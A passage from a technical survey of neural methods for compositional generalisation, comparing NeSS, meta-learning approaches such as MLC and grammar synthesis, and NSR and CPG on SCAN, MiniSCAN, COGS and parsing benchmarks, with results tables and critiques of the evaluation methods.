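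On SCAN, NeSS learned to group "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice", "and" with "after", and the verbs that have their own actions with each other. "And" and "after" differ only in the order of their outputs, since "x and y" gives X Y and "x after y" gives Y X. "Turn", "around" and "opposite" each ended up in a category alone. NeSS had as many categories available as there are words, so it could have kept every word separate.

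The controller treats "twice" and "thrice" alike when it chooses an operation because they share a category. The stack still receives each word's own vector, so the network that supplies arguments can specify two copies for "twice" and three for "thrice".

The idea is broader than equivariance, which means that swapping symbols in the input swaps the corresponding symbols in the output and changes nothing else. Replacing "walk" with "jump" fits that description, but replacing "twice" with "thrice" doesn't because it makes the output longer. An earlier network with equivariance built into its architecture scored 99.1% on Jump and 92.0% on Around Right, but only 15.9% on Length.

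Categories also partly serve the purpose of variables in LANE, which keep the contents of a slot from affecting the template. NeSS keeps a vector computed from the finished piece itself, so the controller can receive different vectors for JUMP and WALK. NeSS has to learn that they belong to the same category before it can reliably handle them the same way.

### "Jump around right thrice"

The Length split shows why grouping "twice" with "thrice" matters. After step 6 of the trace above, the lower frame holds JUMP and "around", and the top frame holds RTURN. If the command is "jump around right thrice", the next word is "thrice", and the controller can either POP or SHIFT.

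With POP, the machine completes "jump around right" as before, which gives eight actions. It then reads "thrice" and makes three copies, for the correct total of 24. With SHIFT, it in effect parses "right thrice" as a phrase, because it reads "thrice" while only RTURN is in the top frame and produces RTURN RTURN RTURN. Applying "around" then gives RTURN RTURN RTURN JUMP four times, or 16 actions.

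Both ways of parsing fit all the training data. "Jump around right thrice" and its versions with "walk", "look" and "run" each have 24 actions, which is too long for the training set. Training does include "turn around right thrice", but "turn around right" is four RTURNs, so both parses give 12 RTURNs. The training set also includes "jump around right twice", which has 16 actions and does require POP. That example determines how to parse the longer command only if the controller puts "twice" and "thrice" in the same category.

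Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the category predictors. Two of five runs still reached 100%, but the other three fell to about 20%. Those three may have failed on the commands that contain "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" after a verb other than "turn". These make up 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands in the Length split, so a model that failed on all of them and no others would score 19.8%. CGPS had a similar score, and Chen and colleagues attribute the low Length scores of earlier networks mainly to the same phrases.

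The two successful runs show that NeSS can find the right parse without categories. But nothing in the training data favours it over the wrong one, so the outcome can vary with the random start of training. Five runs give only a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs.

It is also the only part of the design that Chen and colleagues tested in this way, and they did so after reviewers asked. In the published reviews, one reviewer also asked whether the model needs each of its operations, the easy-to-hard training order and the limited view of the stack, but the paper does not report experiments on these. There is therefore a good theoretical reason to expect the limited view to help, but no direct measurement of how much it contributes.

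Another reviewer objected to the draft's claim that NeSS makes no assumptions about the format of the grammar. The reviewer argued that the kinds of equivalence NeSS looks for affect the kinds of generalisation it can make. NeSS's method of matching words by position supports this objection. It works when equivalent words occupy the same place in commands of the same length, as "twice" and "thrice" do, but it would miss two words with the same function if one came before the verb and the other after it.

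### Results on SCAN and MiniSCAN

Chen and colleagues tested NeSS on four SCAN splits. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they did not use the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits.

| Model | Simple | Jump | Around Right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equivariant network | 100% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 0% |
| LSTM with a differentiable stack | 100% | 0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

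The last row is useful because that network also has a stack. Its stack is differentiable, meaning it can push or pop an item partially, so backpropagation can train it directly. The network still did badly, so having a stack is evidently not enough to solve these splits. We can't tell from this comparison what else is needed, because NeSS also differs in its exact operations, its search for traces and its categories.

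On MiniSCAN, NeSS scored 100% in five independent runs after training on the 14 examples. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* reports lower averages for people, with 84.3% in the first three stages of the experiment, which each tested a single function, and 76.0% in the final stage, which required combining functions. Both human averages exclude participants who failed attention checks or did not complete the study phase in time. With no exclusions, accuracy in the single-function stages was 72.0%.

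People and NeSS also start with different assumptions about the language. About a quarter of the human errors came from assuming that each word stands for exactly one circle, which is a reasonable guess about an unknown language but wrong here. NeSS has operations that suit this language well. One of the language's functions repeats a colour three times, another alternates two colours, and the third reverses the order of two pieces. Once the machine has translated the parts, each function takes a single CONCAT_S, with positions (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0) respectively. NeSS has to learn which positions go with which word, but its operations already allow words to repeat and reorder things. Its score is therefore good evidence that it can learn such functions from very little data, but weaker evidence that it learns better than people.

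### Parsing much longer inputs

The hardest test of length uses two small programming languages, While, which is imperative, and Lambda, which is functional. The task is to turn a program into its parse tree, which shows how the parts of the program nest. NeSS writes the tree as a sequence. To build a node, it collects the node's children with CONCAT_M, writes the node's label with REDUCE and joins the label and children with CONCAT_S.

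The main training set for each language has only 100 to 150 examples, which together cover every construction in the grammar. According to *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, the average training input is 9.3 tokens long for While and 5.6 for Lambda. Test inputs have up to 5,000 tokens. NeSS parsed all of them correctly in five independent runs.

A perfect score at this length requires the controller to choose correctly at almost every step. An input of 5,000 tokens takes at least 5,000 operations, since the machine needs one SHIFT for each token. If the controller chose correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would process fewer than 1% of such inputs without a mistake. This supports the explanation that the narrow view reduces parsing to a limited set of cases, which the controller can learn completely.

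The networks without a symbolic machine failed on longer inputs, even when they had learned the training data. The LSTM with a differentiable stack scored 100% on the While training examples and 0% on test inputs of 10 tokens. More training data helped only at the lengths seen in training. A network that generates trees directly, trained on a larger set of 50-token inputs, scored 99.6% on new While programs of that length but 0% on programs of 500 tokens. NeSS scored 100% at both lengths.

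The earlier parsing machine had already achieved the same perfect scores on all these tests. Its designers created the benchmark and based the machine on shift-reduce parsing, a standard method for analysing programming languages. The result is less surprising than the one on SCAN because both machines have operations that closely match the task. NeSS's contribution is to keep this parsing ability in a machine that can also copy and rearrange output, as SCAN requires.

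## Training on many invented languages to infer the rules of a new one

LANE and NeSS each learn a single language, and their designers built in the variable slots or the symbolic machine that the language needs. Another approach is to train a network on many languages. If "jump" means WALK in one training problem and LOOK in the next, the network cannot store a meaning for "jump" in its weights and has to infer it from examples that come with the problem. Each problem, called an episode, contains support examples, which are inputs paired with their outputs, and queries, which are inputs for the network to translate. Training across many episodes is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network handles a new language using only that language's support examples.

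### Permutation training

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this idea to SCAN. Each training episode contained 20 support commands and 20 queries, and randomly reassigned the verbs "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" to the four corresponding actions. The other words kept their meanings. If an episode assigned "jump" to WALK, for example, "jump twice" became WALK WALK. Lake excluded the assignment that is correct in SCAN, leaving 23 of the 24 possible assignments for training. At test time, the network received the four single verbs with their correct actions as support examples and had to translate the composed "jump" commands of the Jump split.

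The network is a recurrent encoder and decoder with an external memory. The memory stores two vectors for each support example, a key computed from the input and a value computed from the output. The network looks up each word of the query with

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the vectors for the query's words, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $m$ is the length of each vector. The result for each word is a weighted average of the stored outputs, with the most weight on examples whose inputs match the word best. In "jump twice", the vector for "jump" can retrieve JUMP from memory, and the network already knows from earlier episodes what "twice" does.

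This network scored 99.95% on Jump, while the same network without the memory and with ordinary training scored 0.03%. The comparison somewhat favours the first network, because commands such as "jump twice" appear throughout the permuted training, usually with other meanings. In 5 of the 23 assignments, "jump" means JUMP and only the other verbs' meanings are swapped. Lake therefore ran a stricter version with 20 extra verbs and 20 extra actions, in which training never paired "jump" with JUMP, and accuracy was still 98.71%. A similar set-up with two additional directions gave 99.96% on Around Right.

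A network can easily fail to use its memory. Lake normally included the support examples among the queries, so the network had to practise retrieving them. Without this practice, accuracy in the four-verb version fell to 5.43%. The network typically learned the fixed words, such as "twice", but not the verbs whose meanings changed. In the version with 24 verbs, the practice made no difference, presumably because guessing without the memory almost never worked.

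On the Length split the method scored only 16.64%, compared with 7.71% for the ordinary network. Lake had designed every training episode for this test to require generalising from short commands to longer ones, with support commands that needed fewer than 12 actions and queries that needed 12 to 22. He does not establish why the method failed, but the design suggests two reasons. Permutation forces the network to look up the verbs, but the words that determine the length of the output, such as "twice" and "around", mean the same in every episode, so the network can store their meanings in its weights, as an ordinary network does. It also never practises writing more than 22 actions in training.

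### Writing a grammar and checking it

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, kept the episodes but had the network produce a grammar, which an ordinary program then applies to the queries. Once the grammar is correct, long outputs are no harder than short ones, because the program can apply the rule x twice → X X to a phrase of any length.

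The system handles a new language in four steps:

1. Two LSTMs read each support example and turn it into a vector.
2. A third LSTM writes a candidate grammar one token at a time, attending to those vectors.
3. The program applies the candidate to every support input and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. If they all match, the program translates the queries. If not, the network samples another candidate, at a rate of about 35 per second. When time runs out, the system uses the grammar that explained the most examples.

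Nye and colleagues sample the grammar $G$ of each training language from a hand-written meta-grammar, generate a set of examples $\mathcal{X}$ from it, and train the network to maximise the average of $\log p_\theta(G \mid \mathcal{X})$, the log-probability that it outputs $G$ when given $\mathcal{X}$. Because every training problem comes with its correct grammar, the network does not need the trial and error that LANE needs.

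In the version for SCAN, each sampled grammar has 4 to 9 primitive rules, such as run → RUN, and 3 to 7 higher-order rules, which contain variables. The meta-grammar assigns words to rules at random. In one published sample, "twice" means WALK, "jump" means RTURN, and "left" repeats the phrase before it five times. The network trained for 48 hours on about nine million grammars.

SCAN's training sets are too large for the network to process in full, so it receives 100 examples at a time. If it finds no matching grammar within 20 seconds, it draws a new set of 100. The table shows the results and the average amount of search required.

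| Split | With search | Without search | Search time | Grammars tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 13.3% | 34 seconds | 1,296 |
| Jump | 100% | 3.5% | 75 seconds | 2,993 |
| Around Right | 100% | 0% | 36 seconds | 1,466 |
| Length | 100% | 0% | 39 seconds | 1,516 |

Without search, the system builds its grammar by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the result is usually wrong. The perfect scores therefore depend on checking a grammar and trying another if it fails. They also depend on the supply of examples. When the system was limited to its original 100 examples, it scored only 43.3% on Jump after three minutes of search, though it still scored 98.4% or more on the other splits. Nye and colleagues also adjusted which examples the system received, matching the command lengths to those in its training and including "opposite" and "around" more often.

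Search also helps with grammars larger than any in training. In a separate experiment with languages like MiniSCAN, the training grammars had 2 to 4 higher-order rules and the test grammars had 7 to 13. With search, accuracy fell from 96.0% with 7 rules to 77.5% with 13. Without search, it was between 48.5% and 62.5%, about the same as Lake's network trained on the same distribution.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

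In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) went back to translating queries directly. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic parts. The network takes the query and all the support examples as one input and outputs the query's translation.

Training uses 100,000 episodes, each with its own random grammar. Each grammar has three functions and four primitives, which stand for coloured circles. A function takes either one argument, which comes before its name, or two, one on each side. Its output repeats and reorders the arguments, as in u lug x → X U X U U. Each episode has 14 support examples and 10 queries, and no input or output is longer than eight symbols.

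Lake and Baroni compared MLC with 25 people who learned the MiniSCAN language. People gave the answer that follows from the rules in 80.7% of cases, and MLC did so in 82.4% when it sampled answers from its output probabilities. For outputs longer than those in the examples, people did so in 72.5% of cases and MLC in 77.8%. People and MLC also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating every word as exactly one circle.

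Lake and Baroni partly built this resemblance into the training by replacing 20% of the correct answers with human-like errors, to match the human error rate. The figures for MLC also come from the most systematic of ten training runs. That network scored 100% when it always gave its most likely answer, while the average over all ten runs was 92.9%, according to the paper's supplement. A symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same error tendencies predicted the human answers equally well. The experiment therefore shows that a standard network can learn to behave much like people on this task, but it gives no reason to prefer the network to explicit rules as an explanation of human behaviour. MLC predicted people's answers better than the symbolic model in another task, where participants guessed meanings without any examples, but for that task it had trained on other participants'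 guesses.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni trained separate networks with a version of permutation training. Accuracy was 99.78% on SCAN's Jump test, 99.96% on its Around Right test and 99.13% on the COGS tests that use known words in new ways. It was 0% on SCAN's Length test and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query differs from the support examples within its own episode. They write that a network has to be "optimized for the kinds of generalizations it will be asked to make".

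### Failures on familiar kinds of episode

Two groups of critics found that MLC is often unreliable even on episodes like those in training, where by that account it should be reliable.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas tested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained without human-like errors and released. They kept the MiniSCAN language and its support examples and changed only the queries. The network answered 51 of 100 randomly generated queries correctly for every assignment of words to colours, and failed on 25 for every assignment.

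One failure involves "surround", a function with the rule u surround v → U V U. In this example, "dax" means RED and occurs in several support examples, while "fep" means BLUE and occurs only by itself. The network could handle "fep surround fep after fep thrice", but its accuracy on "dax surround fep after fep thrice", which should give BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED, was only 46%, or 70% if one also accepts a different bracketing. Accuracy also depended on the colours, although they are arbitrary labels. It was 62% when the isolated word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

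Lake suggested to the critics that the fixed order of the support examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, so the order of the examples, which should be irrelevant, also affects the answers. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn to repeat a circle two to eight times, the range covered in its training, but not once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included rules of lengths three and five.

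The other critics first asked how new the test grammars were. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, and found that 179 of them used a combination of three functions that had already appeared in training with different words and colours. A later paper by much the same team, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), puts the number at 178 and finds only one grammar with a function of a new form. High validation accuracy therefore mostly shows that the network can attach new words to familiar rules.

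Even so, Woydt and colleagues found that the network scored only 41% on one validation episode, where it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only support example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", so the network had to separate their effects. A learner could do this if it had worked out the rule for "thrice" from the other examples.

Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of MLC, which reached 95.2% accuracy on the validation queries. Within the range of input lengths used in training, its accuracy fell from 98.4% for two words to 64.5% for eight. For nine words, just outside that range, it was 16.3%. When given the correct first eight symbols of a longer output, the network assigned a probability of at least 98% to stopping there. It had learned the maximum length as if it were part of the task, which may also be why Lake's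 earlier network failed on the Length split.

Willkomm and colleagues' most telling experiment uses only familiar lengths and rules. One function, f, reverses two phrases, as "after" does in SCAN, and another, g, keeps them in order, as "and" does. The support examples demonstrate both functions and their pairwise combinations. The queries use f, g and f again, like "walk after run and look after jump". The researchers first tested the inner expression of each query separately from the outer function, which they applied to the correct result of the inner expression. The network got both parts right in 98.8% of cases. It got no full query right, and in about 80% of cases it answered as if all three functions were f.

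This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network learned the rules and how to combine them. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the network instead substitutes new symbols into patterns it has practised, and a further comparison supports them. The network scored 95% on rules that paired a familiar input pattern with an output pattern it had seen only with other inputs. It scored between 13% and 45% on rules that changed something the meta-grammar keeps fixed, such as the position of the function's name, although the support examples demonstrated both kinds of rule equally often.

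Neither group tested people on the new queries, so MLC's answers to them could still be human-like. The stronger claim that MLC is systematic would not hold even if people answered the same way, because the network's answers to whole queries contradict its answers to their parts.

### What the meta-grammar supplies

A common objection to these methods is that the meta-grammar already contains the answer, and this is true of the rule synthesiser. Nye and colleagues extended their meta-grammar to include SCAN. They let a word such as "turn" translate to nothing, so that "turn left" gives only LTURN, and they let a grammar end with a rule that swaps two neighbouring words, so that "walk left" gives LTURN WALK. The grammar that the system found for SCAN has seven primitive rules, six higher-order rules and the swap rule, which is well within the limits. If a language needed a kind of rule that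 the meta-grammar lacks, the search could not find the correct grammar.

But the system still has to find the correct grammar among an enormous number. Nye and colleagues sampled directly from the meta-grammar for three minutes, at about 60 grammars per second, and scored at most 0.04% on any split. Enumerating grammars at about 1,000 per second did no better. The neural network needed only 1,300 to 3,000 attempts on average, so it must have learned a great deal about which grammars fit which examples. Lake's network scored below 1% on every SCAN split after training on the same meta-grammar. It had scored 99.95% on Jump after permutation training, but that task was much easier because only the meanings of the verbs changed. Training on a meta-grammar that includes the correct grammar is evidently not enough for a network that translates commands directly.

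Nye and colleagues also tested the system on the number words of real languages, which they could control less than invented ones. They wrote a new meta-grammar after studying how English, Spanish and Chinese express numbers, then tested the system on six languages they had not consulted. It scored 100% on Japanese, Italian and Korean, 94.5% on Greek, 75.5% on French and 69.5% on Vietnamese. However, they had built a good deal of knowledge about numbers into the meta-grammar, including the assumption that every language counts in tens.

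The objection is stronger against MLC, which cannot check a proposed rule against the examples. Lake and Baroni's best answer is a test in which MLC scored over 99% on 26 rules that had not occurred in any training episode. All 26 produce eight symbols, the maximum length. A function with two arguments has 2⁸ − 2 = 254 possible outputs of that length, since each position holds one argument or the other and both must appear. The 26 rules were therefore new arrangements of a very familiar kind. The queries also applied each rule only to single words, so the network could copy the pattern from a support example and change the colours. The test is good evidence that MLC does not just memorise individual rules, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a new kind of rule.

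An extension of MLC to visual puzzles raises the same issue. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 5.7 million parameters on small grids of coloured shapes. In one episode, an object's shape might mean that it rotates, its colour that it moves right, and a neighbouring object that it grows to the left. The support examples show these changes singly and in pairs, and the queries require all three at once. The network did well on combinations of three changes that had not occurred in training, and outperformed several general-purpose language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Willkomm and colleagues point out that removing the pairs from training reduced its accuracy on the three-way combinations from 87% to 21%. The network could go one step beyond the combinations it had practised, but did poorly when it had to go two.

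Willkomm and colleagues expect that a broader meta-grammar would extend the range of rules a network can handle, but would not guarantee anything beyond that range. Changing the mix of training rules can also make generalisation worse. In MLC's training, short rules are much more common than long ones. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network with all lengths from two to eight equally common, it struggled to generalise at all.

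## Attaching a small program to each word or grammar rule

A parse tree shows how the parts of an expression group together. If each node has a small program that computes its meaning from the nodes below it, running the programs from the leaves upwards gives the meaning of the whole expression. Two systems use this design to learn a single language, without the many invented languages that Nye and colleagues or Lake and Baroni trained on. NSR, from Li, Zhu and colleagues' *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2024), attaches a program to each word and learns to build the tree. The Compositional Program Generator (CPG) of Klinger and colleagues attaches a program to each grammar rule, but users must supply the grammar.

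### NSR's three modules

NSR's tree has one node for each symbol in the input. A node's value depends only on its own symbol and its children's values. The tree for the SCAN command "jump left after walk twice" is as follows.

| Word | Children | Value |
|---|---|---|
| jump | none | JUMP |
| left | jump | LTURN JUMP |
| walk | none | WALK |
| twice | walk | WALK WALK |
| after | left, twice | WALK WALK LTURN JUMP |

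A perception module turns the raw input into symbols, a parser arranges them in a tree, and a program for each symbol computes the values. On SCAN the words are already symbols, so NSR does not need the perception module. NSR uses all three parts on arithmetic from the HINT benchmark, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics*. For the expression 7 + 4 × 4, a system receives only the images of the symbols and the answer, 23. It gets no label for the image that shows a 7, no rule that multiplication comes before addition, and no definitions of the symbols.

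The perception module is an image-recognition network that gives each image $x_i$ a probability for every possible symbol $w_i$. The probability of a whole sequence $s$ is the product:

$$p(s \mid x; \theta_p) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid x_i; \theta_p).$$

The parser reads the symbols from left to right and keeps unfinished ones on a stack. SHIFT moves the next symbol onto the stack. LEFT-ARC makes the second item from the top a child of the top item, and RIGHT-ARC makes the top item a child of the one below it. Both arc transitions remove the child from the stack. The correct parse of 7 + 4 × 4 takes nine transitions, plus a final one that marks + as the root.

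| Step | Transition | New link | Stack afterwards | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | – | 7 | + 4 × 4 |
| 2 | SHIFT | – | 7 + | 4 × 4 |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC | 7 under + | + | 4 × 4 |
| 4 | SHIFT | – | + 4 | × 4 |
| 5 | SHIFT | – | + 4 × | 4 |
| 6 | LEFT-ARC | 4 under × | + × | 4 |
| 7 | SHIFT | – | + × 4 | – |
| 8 | RIGHT-ARC | 4 under × | + × | – |
| 9 | RIGHT-ARC | × under + | + | – |

Step 5 determines the grouping. If the parser chose RIGHT-ARC there, the 4 would become a child of the plus sign, and the expression would be grouped as (7 + 4) × 4. The correct choice depends on the next symbol, which is a multiplication sign. A small neural network chooses each action based on 18 items: the top three on the stack, the next three unread symbols, and certain children and grandchildren of the top two stack items. Like the controller in NeSS, it receives only a bounded part of a long input.

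The programs use a few primitives, including 0, inc (add one), dec (subtract one), == (test for equality), if, some basic list operations, and recursion, which lets a program call itself. On HINT, NSR learned addition as a form of counting, in which x + y is x if y is 0, and otherwise (x + 1) + (y − 1). It then defined multiplication as repeated addition.

To find a program, NSR uses a modified version of DreamCoder, a program synthesis system in which a neural network guides the search. Given a set $D_c$ of input–output examples for a symbol $c$, it looks for the program $\rho$ that maximises

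$$p(D_c \mid \rho)\; p(\rho \mid L),$$

where $L$ is the set of primitives. The first factor measures how well the program fits the examples. The second is the program's probability before any examples, which is usually higher for short programs because they take fewer choices to build. It therefore favours general rules over long lists of special cases, much as the simplicity reward does in LANE.

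### Learning from trees that nobody has labelled

The training data contain the input $x$ and the answer $y$ but not the tree. Li and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the trees that could have produced the answer. A tree $T$ consists of symbols $s$, links $e$ and values $v$, and the likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x; \Theta) = \sum_{s,e,v} p(s \mid x; \theta_p)\; p(e \mid s; \theta_s)\; p(v \mid s, e; \theta_l)\; p(y \mid v).$$

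The first three factors come from the perception module, the parser and the programs. The last is 1 if the value at the root is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so trees with a wrong answer at the root add nothing to the sum.

Suppose NSR gives the correct tree for 7 + 4 × 4 a probability of 0.06. Suppose it also gives 0.02 to a tree that misreads the images as 3 + 5 × 4, which happens to equal 23 too, and nothing to any other tree with that value. The likelihood of 23 is then 0.08. Once we know that the answer is 23, the correct tree has a probability of 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 and the misreading has 0.25. These are the posterior probabilities, and they determine how training should change each module. For perception, the gradient is

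$$\nabla_{\theta_p} \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T \mid x, y)}\big[\nabla_{\theta_p} \log p(s \mid x; \theta_p)\big],$$

and the formulas for the other two modules have the same form. If NSR can sample a tree from the posterior, it can treat that tree as correct and train each module on its own part of it.

Li and colleagues avoided the kind of reinforcement learning LANE uses because it can converge slowly or inconsistently. Exact sampling from the posterior is also impractical, because very few of the possible trees give the right answer, so NSR searches near its first prediction for a tree that does.

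### Repairing a wrong tree

The learning algorithm alternates between deduction and abduction, which is reasoning back from a result to a likely explanation. In the deduction step, NSR builds a tree from its current best guesses. If the result is wrong, the abduction step starts at the root with the correct answer as its target. It keeps a queue of possible revisions and takes the most probable one first. At each node, it considers four kinds of change:

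- give the node a different symbol, if that produces the target
- regroup the node and its children, if that produces the target
- keep the symbol but set its value to the target, which means that its program was wrong
- calculate the value that each child would need for the node to reach its target, and continue the search there

The search stops when it finds a tree with the right answer or reaches a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues show three wrong trees for 7 + 4 × 4, each with an error in a different module.

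| Error in the first tree | Result | Repair | What NSR learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads one of the 4s as a 7 | 7 + 28 = 35 | Read that image as a 4 | Which symbol the image shows |
| It groups 7 + 4 together | 11 × 4 = 44 | Move the addition's 4 under the multiplication | Which transitions the parser should choose |
| It gives 4 × 4 the value 8 | 7 + 8 = 15 | Set that value to 16 | An example for the multiplication program |

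The repair of 35 takes the most steps. At the root, the tree adds 7 and 28, but the target is 23. Neither another operator nor regrouping gives 23, so the search works out the value the multiplication would need, which is 23 − 7 = 16. The multiplication's children are 4 and 7, and no other operator makes 16 from those, so the search moves down again. The misread 7 would have to be 16 / 4 = 4, so the search changes the symbol for that image to 4, and the tree now gives 23.

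NSR could also reach 23 by still reading the image as a 7 but changing the meaning of the symbol 7 to four, or by changing addition so that 7 plus 28 gives 23. The search compares these revisions by their probability under the current modules. If NSR has already learned what most digits mean, changing its reading of one untidy image is the more probable revision.

NSR repeats this for every training example and then trains the three modules separately on the repaired trees. Some of those trees will be wrong, like the one for 3 + 5 × 4. This is similar to the problem of degenerate traces, since a wrong explanation can still give the correct answer. But all examples share the same modules, and a perception module that reads 7s as 3s would get many other expressions wrong. Repairs that work across the whole dataset should therefore gradually replace those that don't.

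The search extends "back-search" from *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Back-search passes an error from the root of a reasoning tree down to its leaves and uses the most probable correction as a training label for a neural network. Li and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that NSR's search acts as a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution through a series of small random changes. They do not prove this separately for NSR, whose search can also change the grouping and the meanings of symbols.

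### The programs for SCAN

On SCAN, NSR represents the six actions as the numbers 1 to 6 and an output as a list of numbers. It builds each number by counting, so JUMP is inc inc inc inc 0, or 4. The table shows some of the programs it learned from the Length split. In the table, + joins two lists.

| Word | Program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| turn | empty list | adds no action |
| jump | the list containing 4 | JUMP |
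| left | x → 5 placed before x | puts LTURN before x |
| opposite | x → first item of x placed before x | repeats the first action |
| around | x → x + x + x + x | makes four copies of x |
| twice | x → x + x | makes two copies of x |
| and | x, y → x + y | keeps the order |
| after | x, y → y + x | reverses the order |

For "jump around left", "jump" gives JUMP, "left" changes this to LTURN JUMP, and "around" makes four copies of the result. "Turn around left" needs no special rule. Because "turn" gives an empty list, "left" produces LTURN alone, and "around" makes four copies of it. The program for "twice" is the rule x twice → X X in a different notation. It works on a list of any length, including lists longer than any in training.

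NSR scored 100% on Simple, Jump, Around Right and Length in all five runs, but Li and colleagues did not test it on the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. NSR has no easy-to-hard training schedule and no counterpart to the category predictors in NeSS. It also handles PCFG SET and much of HINT with largely the same design.

The learned programs may explain why NSR doesn't need categories on the Length split, where NeSS needed them to parse "jump around right thrice" reliably. In NSR, "around" repeats the whole of x four times and "thrice" repeats it three times. Either order gives twelve copies, so the output is correct whichever word the parser applies first.

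Li and colleagues also tested which words the parser treats alike by swapping pairs of words in the test commands and measuring how often the predicted links stayed the same. They found three groups that nobody had specified in advance: the five verbs; "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice" and "thrice"; and "and" and "after".

The tree for "jump around left" is hard to reconcile with the parser the paper describes. In the tree, "jump" is a child of "left", and "left" is a child of "around". The parser can link only the top two items on its stack, so "around", which stands between "jump" and "left", would have to leave the stack before the parser could link those two words. But a word leaves the stack only when it becomes a child, and "around" is at the top of the tree, so the listed transitions cannot build this tree. They could if the command read "jump left around", which would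 also explain why "left" and "around" ended up in the same group. The paper doesn't mention reordering the words. If someone did reorder them, that step would be knowledge about SCAN that NSR did not learn.

### What four primitives can express

Li and colleagues prove that for any finite dataset in which each input has one output, some version of NSR reproduces every example using only the primitives 0, inc, == and if. They offer this as a reason to expect that NSR will transfer easily to new tasks. The proof has three steps:

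1. Number the training inputs from 0 to N. A large enough neural network can map each input to its number. The perception module does this for the whole input at once, so the tree has a single node and the parser has nothing to do.
2. Build the numbers from 0 and inc, since 2, for example, is inc inc 0. Numbers can represent the outputs in the same way.
3. Write one long program that compares the input's number with each stored number and returns the matching output.

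If $f_p$ is the perception network and $y_i$ is the output for input number $i$, the program is

$$\mathrm{if}\big(f_p(x){=}{=}0,\; y_0,\; \mathrm{if}(f_p(x){=}{=}1,\; y_1,\; \ldots\, \mathrm{if}(f_p(x){=}{=}N,\; y_N,\; \varnothing)\ldots)\big).$$

A program that returns a stored output for each number the network assigns is a lookup table. Suppose the table contains "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", and the network receives "jump twice". If the network assigns the new command a number that is already in use, the program returns the output for one of the three stored commands. Otherwise it returns nothing. It cannot return JUMP JUMP, because that output is not in the table. The program would score 0% on SCAN's Length split, because every test output is longer than any in training.

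The proof would still hold if someone shuffled all the outputs at random, leaving no pattern to learn, so it cannot explain why NSR generalises on SCAN. It shows that the right version of NSR exists, but not that training will find it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lookup table does not generalise. They attribute NSR's generalisation to its modules' equivariance and their ability to build the result for a whole from the results for its parts. The SCAN programs for "left", "opposite" and "around" go beyond the four primitives by using list operations, which suit a task that consists of repeating and rearranging sequences.

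### CPG's modules for grammar rules

CPG starts with a grammar that a person has written. An ordinary parser uses it to turn each sentence into a tree, so CPG does not have to search for hidden trees. It has to learn only what to do at each node. Klinger and colleagues express this with a standard definition of a compositional function:

$$\mu(\alpha(u_1, \ldots, u_n)) = r(\alpha)\big(\mu(u_1), \ldots, \mu(u_n)\big).$$

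Here $\alpha$ is a grammar rule that combines the phrases $u_1$ to $u_n$ into a longer phrase, $\mu$ gives the meaning of a phrase, and $r(\alpha)$ is the module for that rule. Every phrase that the rule builds goes through the same module. On SCAN, all the modules copy actions, and on COGS they all put words or numbers into slots.

A copy module joins the outputs of its parts into one sequence and then chooses which item to copy into each position of the result. For "jump left twice", the dictionary translates "jump" as JUMP and "left" as LTURN. The module for a verb followed by a direction has learned to copy item 2 and then item 1, which gives LTURN JUMP. The module for a phrase followed by "twice" adds a second copy of the sequence. "Twice" adds no action and only selects the rule, whereas in NSR the word has its own program.

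The module makes its choices without seeing the words. Its probabilities come from a single layer of weights whose input is always a vector of ones:

$$P_\theta(\alpha) = \mathrm{GumbelSoftmax}\big(\mathrm{Linear}_\theta(\mathbf{1})\big).$$

The weights belong to the rule, so once CPG has learned to swap the two items for "walk left", it will also swap them for "jump right". CPG uses the Gumbel softmax, which makes a definite random choice while still providing a usable gradient. Backpropagation can then train CPG directly, without the reinforcement learning that LANE uses.

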